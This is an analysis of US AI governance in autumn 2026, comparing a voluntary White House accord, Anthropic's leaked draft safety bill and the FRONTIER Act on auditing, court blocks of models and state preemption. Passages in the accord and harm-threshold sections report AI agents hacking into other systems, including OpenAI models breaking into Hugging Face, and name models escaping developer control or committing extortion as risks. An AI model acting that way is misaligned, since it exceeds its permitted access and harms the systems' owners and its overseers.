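In the weeks before the midterm elections, AI companies helped write two texts about how the federal government should oversee them. Six companies signed the first, a voluntary accord, at the White House on 29 September 2026. The second was a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence until Politico published it on 16 October. Outsiders had no known part in writing either text, but they objected to the bill once they could read it, and within days Anthropic promised to revise part of it.

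### A one-page accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. It sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), adds that the companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. They also agreed to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their AI agents doing.

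The accord has no legal force. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. But a company can only police a rival if it knows what the rival is doing, and developers keep most of their test results to themselves. The companies also share an interest in interpreting words such as "independent" loosely.

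Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves. Reuters also names Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those at the meeting. Neither Reuters nor Axios mentions a researcher, a union, a consumer group, a state official or a firm that only builds on other companies' models. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign this time. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Someone representing those respondents might have asked who would choose the auditors and whether anyone would publish their findings.

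Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He didn't say who might sit on it or what it could demand from a company.

The accord could contribute to capture if it took the place of a law, but it was not capture in itself because it removed no existing rule. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Anthropic already had a proposal for the next step, a confidential bill whose last edit has the same date as the accord.

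### Two bills, one drafted in public

The main AI safety bill in Congress began as a public discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026. LawAI writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan joined him because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. The draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act.

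Anthropic published its policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June, and its draft bill turned that framework into legal language. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page draft marked privileged and confidential, with an empty findings section, three possible titles, and brackets or blanks for the penalties. The text does not name Anthropic, and Rijo treated the company's authorship as unverified. But Anthropic had already said that the bill "represents the proposals" in its framework, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

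The table compares the draft, as press reports describe it, with the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Provision | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 computing operations | Above 10^26 |
| Harm that can justify a block | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce |
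| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from Commerce |
| Evaluators' reports | Every 180 days | At least every six months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Future standards | Only Congress can set them | Commerce sets and updates them |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on frontier safety, and stops states from suspending models | Overrides state rules on frontier safety |

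### When the government could stop a model

The two texts use the same figures for harm, which Anthropic says it took from California law. Anthropic's draft also requires the danger to be foreseeable and imminent. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and theft or extortion by a model without meaningful human oversight.

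In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, written for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, Chen (2026) observes that no publicly known AI incident has reached the threshold. This is a limited objection, because the rule concerns harm that is about to happen, and a successful law might prevent any disaster of that size. Near misses are a bigger problem for the rule. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, an official who wanted to suspend them would have had to show that something far worse was imminent.

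The texts differ most in procedure. Both give an evaluator three days to tell the Commerce Department after concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then issue an emergency order that would bind the developer on receipt, and any dispute about it would come afterwards.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the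 model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case, but listing only the harms of a block helps the developer's lawyers.

### Protection against political abuse

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a long statement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes much of it. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power.

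Anthropic had its own reasons to fear that the government would abuse its power. When the company published its framework, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The administration had also used an export-control directive to force Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline. Mowshowitz, who opposes the draft, calls that episode "terrible" and ad hoc.

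The public has an interest in this protection too. A Secretary who can suspend a model by signing an order can threaten a company that criticises the president, or spare one that supports him. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation helps explain why someone might prefer a judge to make the decision, though it does not show that OpenAI received any favour.

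However, a court can rule only on the cases that reach it. Anthropic's draft would protect a safe model from a hostile Secretary, but it would provide no remedy if a friendly Secretary ignored a dangerous model. No state and no other federal agency or official could suspend the model. A company would therefore have to win over only one body, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite wanted several.

The FRONTIER Act also lets only the Secretary issue emergency orders, but it lets others enforce developers' ordinary duties. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and evaluation reports, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

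Cimino compared the draft's procedure with how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, which stops the danger before the case is argued. A similar clause for AI could preserve much of the protection Anthropic wants with less delay. Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls. If so, the draft would have given Anthropic little protection against the measure that took Fable 5 offline.

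### Evaluators whom developers pay

Under both bills, developers would hire their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft lets a developer pay an evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to yearly audits, in which an outside firm checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety plan.

The rule prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator may still be lenient to keep its client. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, writing it costs the evaluator an expected $5 million.

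Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", because they would not need a licence or have to meet any standard.

The FRONTIER Act discourages evaluators from being lenient by putting their licences at risk. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing developers' safeguards. The department must revoke the licence if models that the organisation approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

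This works only if officials notice the failures. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a victim could sue a licensed evaluator only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The licence requirement would also apply to few developers, because a company would need a licensed evaluator only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The main outside check on the smaller companies the bill covers would be a yearly audit, and auditors would need no licence.

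Licensing has its own risk, which Stigler would have recognised, because the first licence holders may want officials to grant few other licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on barriers to entry among evaluators and on their independence from the industry. Neither bill takes the more direct approach of having the department assign the evaluators and charge developers for the cost.

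### State laws and rules that could not change

Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic wanted state AI rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Both would leave child-safety laws alone. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that getting a court order restricting a frontier model would probably become harder.

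If he is right, the draft would come close to what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no rule. Anthropic can answer that there is no comparable federal law today, and that its draft would add evaluations, safety plans and incident reports. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thinks its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act. So the dispute is partly about what the states would do if Congress didn't restrict them. Hashim expects stronger state laws soon, which would make the draft's limits on the states more harmful.

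The draft would also make the federal rules hard to update. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials write and revise detailed regulations through the notice-and-comment procedure. Downstream firms, researchers and campaigners would therefore have the right to a reasoned reply, which they lacked in the consultation on the AI Action Plan. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have no standard to comment on.

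But the FRONTIER Act is also rigid, because officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If a cheaper model became as dangerous as today's largest ones, it would remain outside the law until Congress acted. The clause would protect small developers from a regulator that kept expanding its reach, and Anthropic had asked for the same protection in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047.

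### What the leak achieved

Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's framework could look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Amodei gave a similar account on 7 December but was more critical of his staff. According to EconoTimes, he said some offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and his team had exceeded its task by writing a complete document. He said the document was not quite a formal bill, admitted that its wording on preemption was too broad, and said he had not read it himself. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

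The blanks and missing sections support his description of an unfinished text. But the company had called it a bill in October, and an aide who received 37 pages of legal language would reasonably have taken them as Anthropic's request. Congressional offices had asked a developer for the text, which shows how much they still depend on the industry's expertise, and in this case they were relying on work that the developer's chief executive had not checked.

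Anthropic's framework had been public since June, but it is hard to object to a general proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models. Critics objected to details that became public with the text, such as who would decide, what they would have to prove and whose losses they would consider. Within four days of its release, specialists at LawAI, Encode and AVERI had criticised particular provisions, and Anthropic had admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough".

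In response to critics, Cimino said the company would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm. He offered only to continue discussing the role of the court.

They had no power to force even that much. The leak threatened Anthropic's reputation for wanting strict rules, and a company without such a reputation could have ignored them more easily. The public also had no right to see the draft. Anthropic's lobbying reports would not have disclosed the draft's contents, and the offices that received it did not have to show it to anyone who might object.

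The FRONTIER Act's sponsors published their draft before introducing the bill, so they got outside criticism without a leak. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Sponsors usually praise their own bills, but ARI, an advocacy group that wanted further changes, also thought the new version was better, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

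### Opposite accusations

That autumn, some critics accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would shut out its rivals, and others accused it of wanting weak rules to prevent strong ones.

Chen made the first accusation, arguing that established companies could adapt to the draft at the lowest cost, while newcomers would have to pay a great deal to enter the market. Sacks warned more generally that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more, EconoTimes reports.

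The limits on company size weaken this argument. Rijo reports that the draft has a revenue test of $500 million. Anthropic's framework, on which the draft is based, also covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Chen counts only five companies large enough for the framework to cover: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it, while one with $50 billion would pay 0.04%. The rule would favour the larger company, but the smaller one could probably afford it. Chen also accepts that most start-ups training models are too small for the framework to cover for now.

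Sacks's concern applies more strongly to the draft's lower tier, which has no revenue test. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^25 operations counts as a frontier developer. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law or the FRONTIER Act. Whether it would hurt small developers depends on how much the lower tier requires of them.

Hashim, who made the second accusation, argued that Congress was unusually open to strong regulation after a summer of AI incidents, and that a weak law would close off the opportunity. Mowshowitz thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first. The clauses they disliked most, on self-certified evaluators and a slow procedure for blocking models, would reduce the burden on every large developer, including OpenAI and Google, and do little to keep out a competitor.

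The second accusation therefore fits the text better. It describes what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, although Congress has passed nothing, so no policy has been captured yet. Amodei's motives are harder to judge, because a company that wanted only weak rules could have supported the accord and stopped there, as Sacks seemed content to do.

A dispute over antitrust law raised the same question about motives. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay whose proposals included a common safety code for the leading companies. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, so he asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly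 supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Companies might well agree to slow down together, either to limit competition or because they feared the risks of a race. But similar public statements alone are not an agreement, and the executives also disagreed in public. Chen reports that three days after Amodei's essay, Altman criticised companies that seemed willing to slow down only if their rivals did.

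An antitrust waiver would be a favour only the government can grant, and companies could misuse it to discuss prices or release dates. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Through guidance, regulators could tell companies which safety topics they may discuss, and customers would keep their right to sue. The White House accord is voluntary, so it cannot change antitrust law.

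### An expert agency, and where the bills stand

Several proposals would give the government more expertise of its own. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license evaluators with advice from expert panels, receive incident reports and review the rules every year. Officials could order an extra evaluation at any time. They would still depend on developers for access to the models, but would rely on them much less to explain the results.

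This office would not be independent of politics, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint its head. The Secretary could also issue or lift an emergency order after consulting the Under Secretary, even if the Under Secretary disagreed. Anthropic's fear of political abuse therefore applies to the FRONTIER Act too. An agency with more independence from the president might ease that fear, but it would need enough money and staff to avoid relying on the companies, a problem senators raised when Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023.

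Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

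None of these proposals has become law. Anthropic's draft had no sponsor or bill number when it leaked. In December, Amodei said he would join the company's lobbying on AI policy in Washington and the states. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.
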